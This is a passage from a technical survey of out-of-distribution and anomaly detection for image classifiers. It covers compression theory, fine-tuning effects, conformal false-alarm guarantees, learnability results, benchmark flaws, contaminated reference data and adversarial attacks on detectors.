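The proof compares only representations that keep all the class information. The second term of the loss is the same for each of them, so the one with the lowest loss keeps the least information overall. Since x_y is enough to determine the class, keeping anything from x_d would raise the loss without adding class information. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls Barney, a purple cartoon character, a dinosaur because colour never mattered in its training.

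The premises are idealised. The features that mark an image as an X-ray are rarely independent of those that show a disease, and real networks don't compress their inputs to the theoretical minimum. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial compression with Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess one quantity from another. For two equally likely domains and an error rate e, it becomes

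$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) \;\ge\; 1 - I(x_d; z)$$

If the representation keeps 0.1 bits about the domain, any rule for guessing the domain is wrong at least 32% of the time. With 0.5 bits, the minimum is 11%.

The theorem also establishes less about unfamiliar domains than its name suggests, because it describes the network on the training data. For example, it allows a network trained on X-rays to have a feature that responds to bright colours, since that feature would be zero for every training image and carry no information there. The same feature would respond strongly to a colour photograph. Experiments are needed to show whether real classifiers have such features.

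*Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* proves a counterpart to this result for networks trained without labels. If a surrogate task depends on one part of the input and the classes depend on another, independent part, a fully compressed representation contains no information about the classes, so no score computed from it can recognise a new class. The paper calls this label blindness and illustrates it with a contrastive network trained on faces. Heat maps showed that the network responded little to the eyebrows and mouth, and the detector failed to find unfamiliar expressions. Choosing only certain expressions for the training set wouldn't help, because that choice gives no information about the part of the input the network's task depends on.

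Label blindness also assumes full compression, which is an idealisation, and it guarantees failure only when OOD inputs differ from the training data in the ignored part alone. Detectors trained without labels can still do well on the usual benchmarks, where the OOD images come from different datasets and differ in many other ways.

### Other domains and new classes

Yang and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on eleven single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as new classes from the same domain, and repeated this five times with different classes. Inputs from other domains included handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

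The table gives FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that each detector misses. The averages exclude a dataset of rocks. All rows use the small DINOv2 encoder, either frozen or fine-tuned to classify the normal images. "Top probability" is the highest probability the classifier assigns to any class.

| Features and score | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, kNN | 79.7% | 0.9% |
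| Fine-tuned, kNN | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| Fine-tuned, top probability | 65.4% | 43.0% |

The first two rows are the most informative because they use the same encoder design and kind of score. Fine-tuning made new classes somewhat easier to detect, though most still went undetected. It made other domains much harder to detect, turning a nearly solved problem into a serious one. A ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights showed much the same pattern after fine-tuning.

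On the same fine-tuned features, the Mahalanobis distance missed fewer inputs from other domains than kNN did, so the features still contained some information about the domain that kNN didn't use. The results therefore don't prove that fine-tuning erased this information, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure mutual information. Poor detection may only mean that the score uses the information badly, as with Li and colleagues' irrelevant directions.

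Individual results can be surprisingly bad. With colon tissue as the normal data and a fine-tuned ResNet-50, detection by top probability missed 53.0% of inputs from other domains, including 96.1% of texture close-ups, the worst case. The paper's abstract gives the 53.0% figure for handwritten digits alone, but the detailed results list 38.2% for digits.

### A filter before the detector

Yang and colleagues propose using the frozen and fine-tuned features one after the other:

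1. The system computes the distance from a new image to its 50 nearest training images, using frozen DINOv2 features.
2. It rejects the image if this distance is above a threshold that 99% of the training images fall below.
3. It passes the remaining images to an ordinary OOD detector, which uses the fine-tuned classifier.

With kNN as the second detector on the fine-tuned DINOv2 features, the filter lowered the share of missed inputs from 25.4% to 3.2% for other domains but raised it slightly for new classes, from 61.9% to 65.2%. On colon tissue, Yang and colleagues also tried ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large activations in a classifier before scoring its logits. The filter cut ReAct's misses from 61.2% to 0.7% on other domains but raised them from 39.0% to 40.6% on new classes.

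The filter does not help detect new classes, because it correctly accepts them as part of the domain. It also rejects about 1% of normal images, regardless of the second detector's result. A few outliers among the training images can weaken the filter by raising the threshold. The rock dataset contained several, including a photograph of a marble countertop, and the filter with kNN still missed 52.5% of inputs from other domains. Lowering the threshold so that 98% of training images passed reduced this to 27.9%, but caused more false alarms.

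DINOv2 may have an unfair advantage on everyday photographs, since it probably trained on many like them. Yang and colleagues included chest X-rays partly for this reason, and the frozen features missed only 0.1% of them when colon tissue was the normal data. The results support the filter but don't show that nearby domains are harder. Yang and colleagues present X-rays as a realistic nearby domain on which classifiers fail, because ReAct missed 41.0% of them. But ReAct missed a larger share of inputs from every other outside domain in that test, and the top probability missed only 3.3% of the X-rays.

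### Networks with the same accuracy

The loss and the training data do not fully determine what information a network's features keep. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different recipes, which include choices such as how long to train and how to alter the images. They tested 21 detectors on each network with eight OOD datasets.

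A classifier's accuracy is a weak guide to how well it detects OOD inputs, though engineers often assume that the two improve together. Up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (correlation 0.38), and most of the less accurate networks had trained on images altered to fool them. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), and networks of similar accuracy differed a great deal in detection. For example, two networks classified about 77.6% of images correctly, but their average AUROCs were 0.897 and 0.841. The first was trained with AugMix, which combines several distorted copies of an image, and the second with MixUp, which blends two different images and their labels.

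Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp and similar training recipes compress the features into a smaller range and narrow the spread of the maximum logits, so normal and OOD scores overlap more. This affects some detectors more than others. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, more than the network or the detector did alone. Several detectors that rescale or cap activations performed best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the network on which researchers usually develop them.

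Detectors differ partly in how well they separate OOD images from normal images that the classifier gets wrong. The top probability separated OOD images from correctly classified normal images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677. kNN scored 0.891 and 0.840, and GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, scored 0.897 on both. The top probability therefore partly measures whether the classifier is wrong, which is the confusion Li and colleagues describe.

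Changing the architecture can hurt detection more than changing the training recipe. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports the following AUROCs with ImageNet as the normal data. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 0.904 | 0.652 | 0.686 |
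| ASH-S | 0.897 | 0.269 | 0.227 |
| ReAct | 0.872 | 0.809 | 0.791 |
| Ranked activation shift | 0.866 | 0.849 | 0.815 |

SCALE is the best of these on ResNet-50. It multiplies all the activations by e^r, where r is the sum of the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. For activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with the first two counted as large, r is 8/7 and the factor is about 3.1. ResNet-50 sets negative activations to zero, so r is always at least 1. The other two networks allow negative activations. For 4, 3, −2 and −4, r is 1/7 and the factor is about 1.2, although the large activations are the same. If the negative activations outweigh the positive ones, r is negative.

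ASH-S uses the same ratio and also removes the smaller activations. It does far worse than guessing on the transformer. Guglielmo and Masana's method avoids the ratio. It sorts a new image's activations by size, replaces each with the average value at that rank in normal images, and computes an ordinary logit score. This loses some accuracy on ResNet-50 but works on all three networks.

Krumpl and colleagues advise people who use heavily customised networks to prefer scores based on distances or feature statistics. However, they tuned the detectors' settings on images that included OOD examples, so a user without such examples could get worse results than the study reports, even with the right kind of score.

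### Two firms and the same cars

Even if an encoder records every difference between inputs, its features don't indicate which differences matter. Reiss and colleagues imagine two firms that look for anomalies among cars. One wants to find new car models and the other unusual driving. If both use the same encoder and the same normal data, each will receive the other's anomalies as false alarms.

Suppose the encoder describes each car with two numbers, one for how unusual the model is and one for how unusual the driving is. Normal cars lie near (0, 0). A new model driven normally is at (4, 0), and a familiar model that swerves between lanes is at (0, 4). Both are 4 units from the centre, so they get the same anomaly score if the score is plain distance. The firm looking for new models should ignore the driving number, and the firm looking for unusual driving should ignore the model number,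 but the detector can't learn which one to ignore from normal data alone. Reiss and colleagues call the right representation unidentifiable in such cases. The same problem arises with the screws photographed under a different lamp.

The firm that studies driving can supply the missing information by labelling what it wants to ignore. Reiss and colleagues describe RedPANDA, a method in which the firm would label each normal example with the car's model. The encoder then learns a representation that leaves out the car's model and keeps the rest, so the firm needs no examples of bad driving. Techniques for separating attributes in this way were still immature when they wrote, and such labels are often unavailable. The firm must also think of each irrelevant attribute beforehand. If it doesn't label the weather, for example, the method may flag the first snowfall as an anomaly.

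An engineer can give similar guidance through the training task. A contrastive encoder trained to match recoloured copies of the same image learns to ignore colour. This suits the firm that studies driving, but it could cause a firm looking for unusual paintwork to miss it.

### Training on sample outliers

Another way to tell a network what matters is to show it examples of OOD data. In outlier exposure, the engineer trains the classifier on normal images as usual and also trains it to be unsure about a collection of outliers:

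$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{normal}}\,\ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\,\ell\big(f(x'), u\big)$$

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, α sets the weight of the outliers, and u gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, the network should assign 10% to each when given an outlier. A detector can then flag inputs for which no class gets a high probability.

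Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and another with outlier exposure, using a separate set of photographs as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD datasets they tried, but not on handwritten digits, probably because digits look so different from the outlier photographs.

However, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% when Li and colleagues tested the two networks on images of the same classes from other collections and on CIFAR-10 images with added fog, blur, noise and other damage. The network had learned to make low-confidence predictions for a wide range of images, and it did the same for blurred images of familiar objects such as trucks.

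Someone could use the ordinary classifier to name objects and the exposed network only for detection. That would protect the classifier's accuracy, but the detector might still reject the blurred truck. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the application. A factory may want to know when its camera goes out of focus, while a driver-assistance system has to recognise trucks in fog.

A classifier with a separate "anything else" class depends even more visibly on the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which have more in common with porcupines than with anything in the extra class. Fort and colleagues' classifier needed only ten labelled images per OOD class, but it had the advantage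 that these images came from the same classes as the anomalies in the test.

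## What can be guaranteed without examples of anomalies

Outlier exposure needs a collection of outliers, and most users have none that resemble the anomalies they will encounter. Normal data alone is enough to guarantee how often a detector will raise false alarms, but guaranteeing how many anomalies it will catch also requires assumptions about the anomalies.

### Setting a threshold on held-out data

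A detector outputs a score, and the user has to decide which scores trigger an alarm. The training images' scores are a poor guide, because the detector was fitted to those images. In a kNN detector, for example, each training image is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero. It is better to set some normal examples aside, score them after training, and compare each new score with theirs.

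Conformal anomaly detection turns this comparison into a p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it for n held-out scores s₁ to s_n as

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where # counts the held-out scores that are at least as high as the score of the new input x. Suppose a factory holds out 999 sound screws, and 4 of them score at least as high as a new screw. The new screw's p-value is then 5/1000, or 0.005.

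The added 1 counts the new screw itself. If that screw is sound and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it lands in the top five with a probability of 5 in 1,000. The same reasoning works for any level α:

$$P\big(p(x) \le \alpha\big) \le \alpha$$

A factory that flags every screw with a p-value of 0.01 or less will therefore flag, on average, at most 1% of its sound screws. This holds for any network and any scoring rule, even a useless one. Random scores, for example, would flag about 1% of the sound screws and about 1% of the damaged ones.

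With n held-out examples, no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n+1), which limits how strict the threshold can be. Roming and colleagues set aside an eighth of their normal photographs. An eighth of the 320 sound screws in the MVTec training set is 40, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/41, or about 0.024. A factory that wanted a 1% false-alarm rate would then never flag anything. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe methods that use every example for both training and calibration by refitting the detector many times on different parts of the data, but these methods need more computation and have weaker guarantees.

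The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that a user usually has only one such set, and it may give a false-alarm rate above the average. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.05, about one user in twenty has an actual false-alarm rate above 9%. With 999 examples, the rate rarely exceeds 6.5%. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values whose guarantee holds for at least a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but these sometimes detect fewer anomalies.

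### When the normal data change

The argument about rankings requires the held-out examples and the new normal input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but photographs taken before and after someone replaces a lamp are not, nor are readings from a machine that is slowly wearing out. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that data collected over time or across a region often violate the assumption, because neighbouring observations depend on one another.

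A small change in the distribution of normal data raises the bound on the false-alarm rate only slightly. According to *ConformalGuard* (2026), the bound rises from α to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, meaning the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, up to 4% of normal inputs may trigger an alarm. However, ε can't be estimated from data collected before the change.

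Physicists look for new particles by flagging unusual collisions within a certain range of masses, and they can calibrate the anomaly detector on collisions just outside that range. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) finds that this calibration gives ordinary collisions the wrong p-values. When the calibration data came from inside the range, 4.5% of ordinary collisions had p-values below 0.05, close to the expected 5%. A real search can't calibrate there, because nobody knows which of those collisions are ordinary. As a possible repair, the paper corrects the p-values with an estimate of how much more common each kind of collision is inside the range than outside it.

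### A million inputs and a hundred anomalies

Even a guaranteed false-alarm rate may be too high when anomalies are rare. Suppose a million inputs include 100 anomalies, and a detector catches 95% of the anomalies and flags 5% of the normal inputs. It raises 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 is true. For half the alarms to be true at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01%.

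Frequent measurements can also produce many false alarms, even when the rate per reading is low. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 to detect attacks from sensor readings. With a reading every ten seconds, that means one false alarm about every three hours.

Users who investigate each alarm may care more about the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this share below a target q. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k inputs. In the example of a million inputs, flagging 100 with q = 0.1 requires p-values of 0.00001 or less, which are possible only with at least 99,999 held-out normal examples.

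Conformal p-values depend on one another because they are all computed from the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually low scores, every new input looks more anomalous. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate on average. But the dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a common test of whether a batch contains any anomalies. When the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size, a Fisher test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) explains that p-values weighted to correct for a change in the normal data lose the property that Benjamini–Hochberg relies on, so they need a different procedure.

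Hennhöfer and colleagues tried the ordinary procedure on Space Shuttle sensor data, using 1,000 held-out examples and a target of at most 20% false alarms among all alarms. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. The theoretical guarantee covers only the 20% target, and only on average. The detector caught so many anomalies because these ones are easy for it to detect, and on other data the same procedure might flag nothing.

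### Why overlap defeats every learner

A user can set a detector's false-alarm rate by counting how many normal examples it flags, but can't measure its detection rate without examples of anomalies. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether any algorithm could make up for the missing examples. They use PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, a framework for proving when a learner's error will approach the best achievable error as its data grow.

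In this setting, the learner trains only on normal examples. Besides these examples, it is given only the set of possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions. At test time, an unknown share π of the inputs comes from an OOD distribution absent from training. OOD detection is learnable if one algorithm approaches the lowest possible error for every possible pair.

Fang and colleagues prove that this requires the following condition for every pair and every π:

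$$\inf_h R_\pi(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_h R_{\text{normal}}(h) + \pi \inf_h R_{\text{OOD}}(h)$$

Here h is a rule for accepting or rejecting inputs, R_normal is its error on normal inputs, R_OOD is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts, and R_π is its error on the mixture. The symbol inf means the lowest error that any available rule can reach or approach. The condition therefore requires that minimizing error on normal inputs does not conflict with minimizing error on OOD inputs.

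Overlap creates this conflict. Suppose a measurement is spread evenly between 0 and 2 on normal parts, and between 1 and 3 on faulty parts. A rule that accepts everything makes no errors on normal parts, and one that rejects everything makes none on faulty parts, so the right-hand side is zero. But any single rule misclassifies some of the parts that measure between 1 and 2, so the left-hand side is above zero.

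The best choice for that middle range depends on how common faults are. If 10% of parts are faulty, accepting the middle range gives an error of 0.05 and rejecting it gives 0.45. If 90% are faulty, the two errors swap. The training data are the same in both cases, and collecting more would only confirm that normal parts lie between 0 and 2.

AUROC doesn't depend on π, but overlap between normal and OOD data causes a similar problem for AUROC. In Li and colleagues' example with normal data from N(0, 1), the best ranking for OOD data centred at 2 is the worst for OOD data centred at −2. Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

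Ruling out overlap between normal and OOD data is not enough either. Fang and colleagues show that if the two can have any distributions that don't overlap, fully connected networks can learn to detect OOD inputs only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows 256³⁰⁷² different images, so the result is of little practical use to someone with 50,000 of them. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work in every setting.

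### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful, partly because they set a weaker requirement. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which one sample size, fixed beforehand, is enough for every possible pair of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm must still stop after a finite number of examples and produce a good rule, but that number may depend on the data and need not be known in advance.

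A simple positive result assumes that every OOD input lies farther than a known distance τ from every possible normal input. The learner draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and accepts only inputs that fall inside a ball. No OOD input can fall inside one, so this rule catches every anomaly. Its only errors are false alarms on normal inputs that no ball covers yet, and these become rarer as the training set grows. The learner can check its progress on fresh normal examples and stop when few of them fall outside the balls.

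How long this takes depends on how widely the normal data are spread, so the result is non-uniform. If the user also knows a maximum size for the normal region, a fixed sample size is enough. The table summarises the results.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD data don't overlap | No | No |
| They are separated by a known gap | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
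| They don't overlap, and the density of one of them is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the normal region has a known maximum size |
| They don't overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the normal data have a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

If the normal region is convex, it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so the learner can safely accept everything between its training examples. But the learner would miss most normal data if nearly all of it lay on the region's boundary, like points on a circle, because a polygon joining any finite set of those points leaves out most of the circle. Requiring the normal data's distribution to have a density rules out that case.

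Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can guarantee an expected error below π(1−π) for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions, where π is the fraction of inputs that are anomalies, if the only assumption is that the two distributions don't overlap. When one input in a hundred is an anomaly, this bound is 0.0099, only slightly below the 0.01 error of a detector that accepts everything.

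They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if a sufficiently simple family of rules always contains a perfect one. In the counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. A finite sample of normal numbers can't show which number to exclude. Rejecting every unseen number would cause too many false alarms, and accepting them all could let the anomaly through.

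The ball rule is the kNN detector from earlier sections, with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. A conformal threshold on the same distances guarantees the false-alarm rate, while a threshold at the true gap guarantees the detection rate. The user can have both guarantees if enough fresh normal examples fall within the gap, but the user doesn't know the gap and can't learn it from normal data. Li and colleagues' network gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, so there may have been no gap in that case. Distance and smoothness also depend on how the data is recorded, as density does in Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates.

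Even when the gap is known, covering the normal region with balls may take an impractical amount of data. Five balls of radius 0.1 cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes at least 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. An encoder's features have hundreds of dimensions, so the method is practical only if the normal features occupy a much thinner region than the full space.

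### What benchmarks measure

Without a guarantee for the detection rate, users rely on benchmarks, which measure it on anomalies that someone else chose, and the result depends heavily on that choice. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet. The table gives FPR@95, the share of OOD images missed, for the best detector on each dataset.

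| OOD dataset | Lowest FPR@95 | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | ViM |
| NINCO | 16.9% | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | NECO |
| Textures | 21.2% | Mahalanobis++ |
| Places | 25.3% | NNGuide |
| Species | 40.2% | Mahalanobis |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | NAC |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

Mahalanobis++ rescales all feature vectors to the same length before computing the distance. The problem would seem nearly solved from the plant results alone. The table's results are also optimistic for every dataset, because choosing the best detector requires OOD examples.

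Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest set, comes from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had rechecked the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 of them without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues examined these and found that 655 clearly showed something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Because these images went through the same collection process as the normal ones, a detector can't recognise them by a difference in source. The selection also makes them unusually hard, since a person had already mislabelled each one. Another 962 did show an ImageNet class, and the annotators couldn't settle the remaining 980. The benchmark leaves those out, but a detector in use would have to handle them.

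The same study shows how much knowing the anomalies would help. Vision-language models compare an image with written class names, and a detector can add names for things outside the normal classes. When a language model generated names of close relatives of each ImageNet class, the lowest FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was about 51%. It fell to 6.0% when the researchers supplied the true names of the OOD classes, so the features could separate these images, but only when the detector had the right names.

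Other benchmarks are too easy, or easy for the wrong reason. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) modelled the colour values of CIFAR-10 pixels with three Gaussians per channel, ignoring the pixels' positions. This crude model detected resized images from LSUN, a collection of scenes, with an average precision of 99.77 out of 100. It scored 58.06 on other LSUN images. When one CIFAR-10 class was the anomaly, it scored 11.17, about what guessing would give if that class made up a tenth of the images. Tack and colleagues found that a simple measure of smoothness also detected these badly resized images well.

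Even when resizing is done correctly, enlarging small images blurs them, so a detector can distinguish them from naturally larger images by sharpness alone. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites an earlier detector tested on celebrity faces, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Its AUROC was 0.999 when researchers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, but 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead. Careful studies now shrink all images to the lowest resolution first, as Barkley and colleagues did.

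Mistakes in a test set can also make detectors look worse than they are. If an image labeled "OOD" actually shows a normal class, a detector is right to accept it, but the benchmark counts this as a miss. *In or Out?* (2023), which introduced NINCO, found that many detectors work better than earlier results suggested once such images are removed.

### Rankings and hidden help

Published rankings of detectors often don't carry over to new data. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, compared well-known methods on 16 pairs of normal and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. The best method depended on the structure of both datasets and sometimes on the amount of normal data. The changing winners in Rozumnyi and colleagues' table show that the best method still varied in 2026.

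Rankings also depend on whether researchers had anomalies to tune with. Škvára, Franců and colleagues (2020) tested classical and deep methods on 40 tabular and 6 image datasets in *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors*. The best method depended on the type of data and on how many known anomalies were available for tuning. Results obtained without anomalies are therefore a better guide for a factory that has no defects to tune on. Barkley and colleagues' results for ReSCOPED come close to this, because they didn't tune it separately for each task.

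In most benchmarks, all the normal images are clean, so a detector can do well even if it wrongly rejects normal objects in unfamiliar conditions, such as a blurred truck. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, added a "full-spectrum" test that includes such images and counts these rejections as errors.

Large pretrained encoders may also succeed partly because their training data included the objects meant to be unfamiliar in the test, as Li and colleagues' results on ImageNet-OOD suggested. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* recommends testing on specialised images instead, such as pathology slides and satellite photographs.

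Direct tests suggest that this exposure usually has only a small effect. *OpenPatch* (2023), a detector for three-dimensional shapes, did only slightly worse after its developers removed every class related to the test from the pretraining data. *Cross-domain Open-world Discovery* (2024) similarly removed classes from the pretraining data of an ImageNet encoder, and accuracy in sorting images of unseen classes hardly changed. Removing classes also left both models with less training data, which could explain part of the small drop.

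Pretraining on the wrong kind of image may be a larger problem than pretraining on the test classes. *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)* (2022) reports that pretrained networks failed badly on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, while a network trained from scratch was nearly perfect. Neither larger networks nor a billion pretraining images helped. These encoders are older than DINOv2, so current ones might perform differently, but the result supports the advice to test on images other than everyday photographs.

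### Anomalies hidden in the normal data

Both the threshold and the detector rely on the reference data being normal. Suppose 2% of them are anomalous, so that 999 held-out examples include about 20 anomalies, and suppose the detector scores every anomaly above every normal input. With α = 0.01, it flags a new input only if at most nine held-out scores are at least as high. A new anomaly has to rank among the top 10 of 21 anomalies to be flagged, so the detector misses more than half of new anomalies. It also raises no false alarms, which the user may take as a sign that it is working.

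Raising α to 0.03 would catch all the anomalies in this example, but the user would have to know the contamination rate to choose that value.

Anomalies in the training data can also damage the scores themselves. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found an extreme case while testing a detector on scanned documents. The memos meant to be anomalies were also one of the training classes. The table compares AUROC before and after Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network. The first detector measures how the features respond when parts of the network are switched off.

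| Detector | Memos in the training data | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Response to switching off parts | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| kNN | 0.634 | 0.924 |

A score of 0.326 means that the detector usually rated memos as more normal than new documents from the other classes. These ratings were correct given its training data. Hidden anomalies in a factory would be far fewer than a whole class, so they would still lower the score, but normally by less.

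Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake in benchmarks. If a classifier trained with labels separates the anomalies almost perfectly while every detector trained without them does poorly, the anomalies may have been in the training data. The check found 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and gave one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It requires labelled anomalies, so people who build benchmarks can use it, but a factory that has never identified a defect can't.

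One defence is to remove suspicious training examples before fitting the detector, as Bergman and colleagues do with their kNN filter. The filter should remove isolated anomalies but may keep repeated ones. If a worn tool leaves the same scratch on twenty screws, the scratched screws are close neighbours of one another, so the filter may rate them as ordinary.

Applying such a filter to the held-out data would also undo the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose the held-out data are clean and the filter removes the 2% with the highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the rest would then flag about 3% of new normal inputs, because those still include the high-scoring ones. A user who can check only part of the data by hand should probably start with the held-out examples, because a few hidden anomalies there can raise the threshold a lot.

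### Inputs altered to look familiar

The anomalies discussed so far were not designed to evade detection. An attacker who can alter an input may be able to make the detector score it as normal while barely changing how it looks to a person. This risk is plausible for any learned score. Bouman and Heskes, for example, found non-digits with tiny reconstruction errors by searching for them.

Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how adversarial attacks affect detection with the maximum logit. They trained a small network on 20 classes of everyday photographs and treated 180 other classes as novel. On unaltered images, the AUROC was 0.83. The attacker had full access to the network and knew which images were novel. Altering the novel images in a single step to raise their logits reduced the AUROC to 0.12. Altering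 them in many smaller steps reduced it to 0.01, so almost every novel image scored as more familiar than almost every known one.

Making known images look novel was harder, but the attack still worked, with an AUROC of 0.34 after one step and 0.06 after many steps. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted this difference from the familiarity hypothesis. An attacker has to raise only one class's logit to make an image look familiar, but may have to lower several to make it look novel.

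Attackers who didn't know which images were novel had to alter all of them in the same way. Raising every image's logits barely lowered the AUROC, because the scores of known and novel images rose together. But a detector in use has a fixed threshold, so AUROC understates the threat. The median altered image scored above the 99th percentile of the original scores, so any sensible threshold set beforehand would have accepted at least half the altered images.

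The study covers one dataset and one small network, so the results may not hold for distances in the features of a large encoder. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not test a defence. They note that earlier researchers made detectors robust by training them on altered normal images and a separate set of OOD images, so this defence also depends on examples of what the detector should reject.

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms on normal inputs and does not cover how many anomalies are detected, so it still holds when an attacker alters only anomalies. Altering normal inputs breaks the guarantee, because they are then no longer exchangeable with the held-out examples. An attacker could use such inputs to overwhelm the operator with false alarms.
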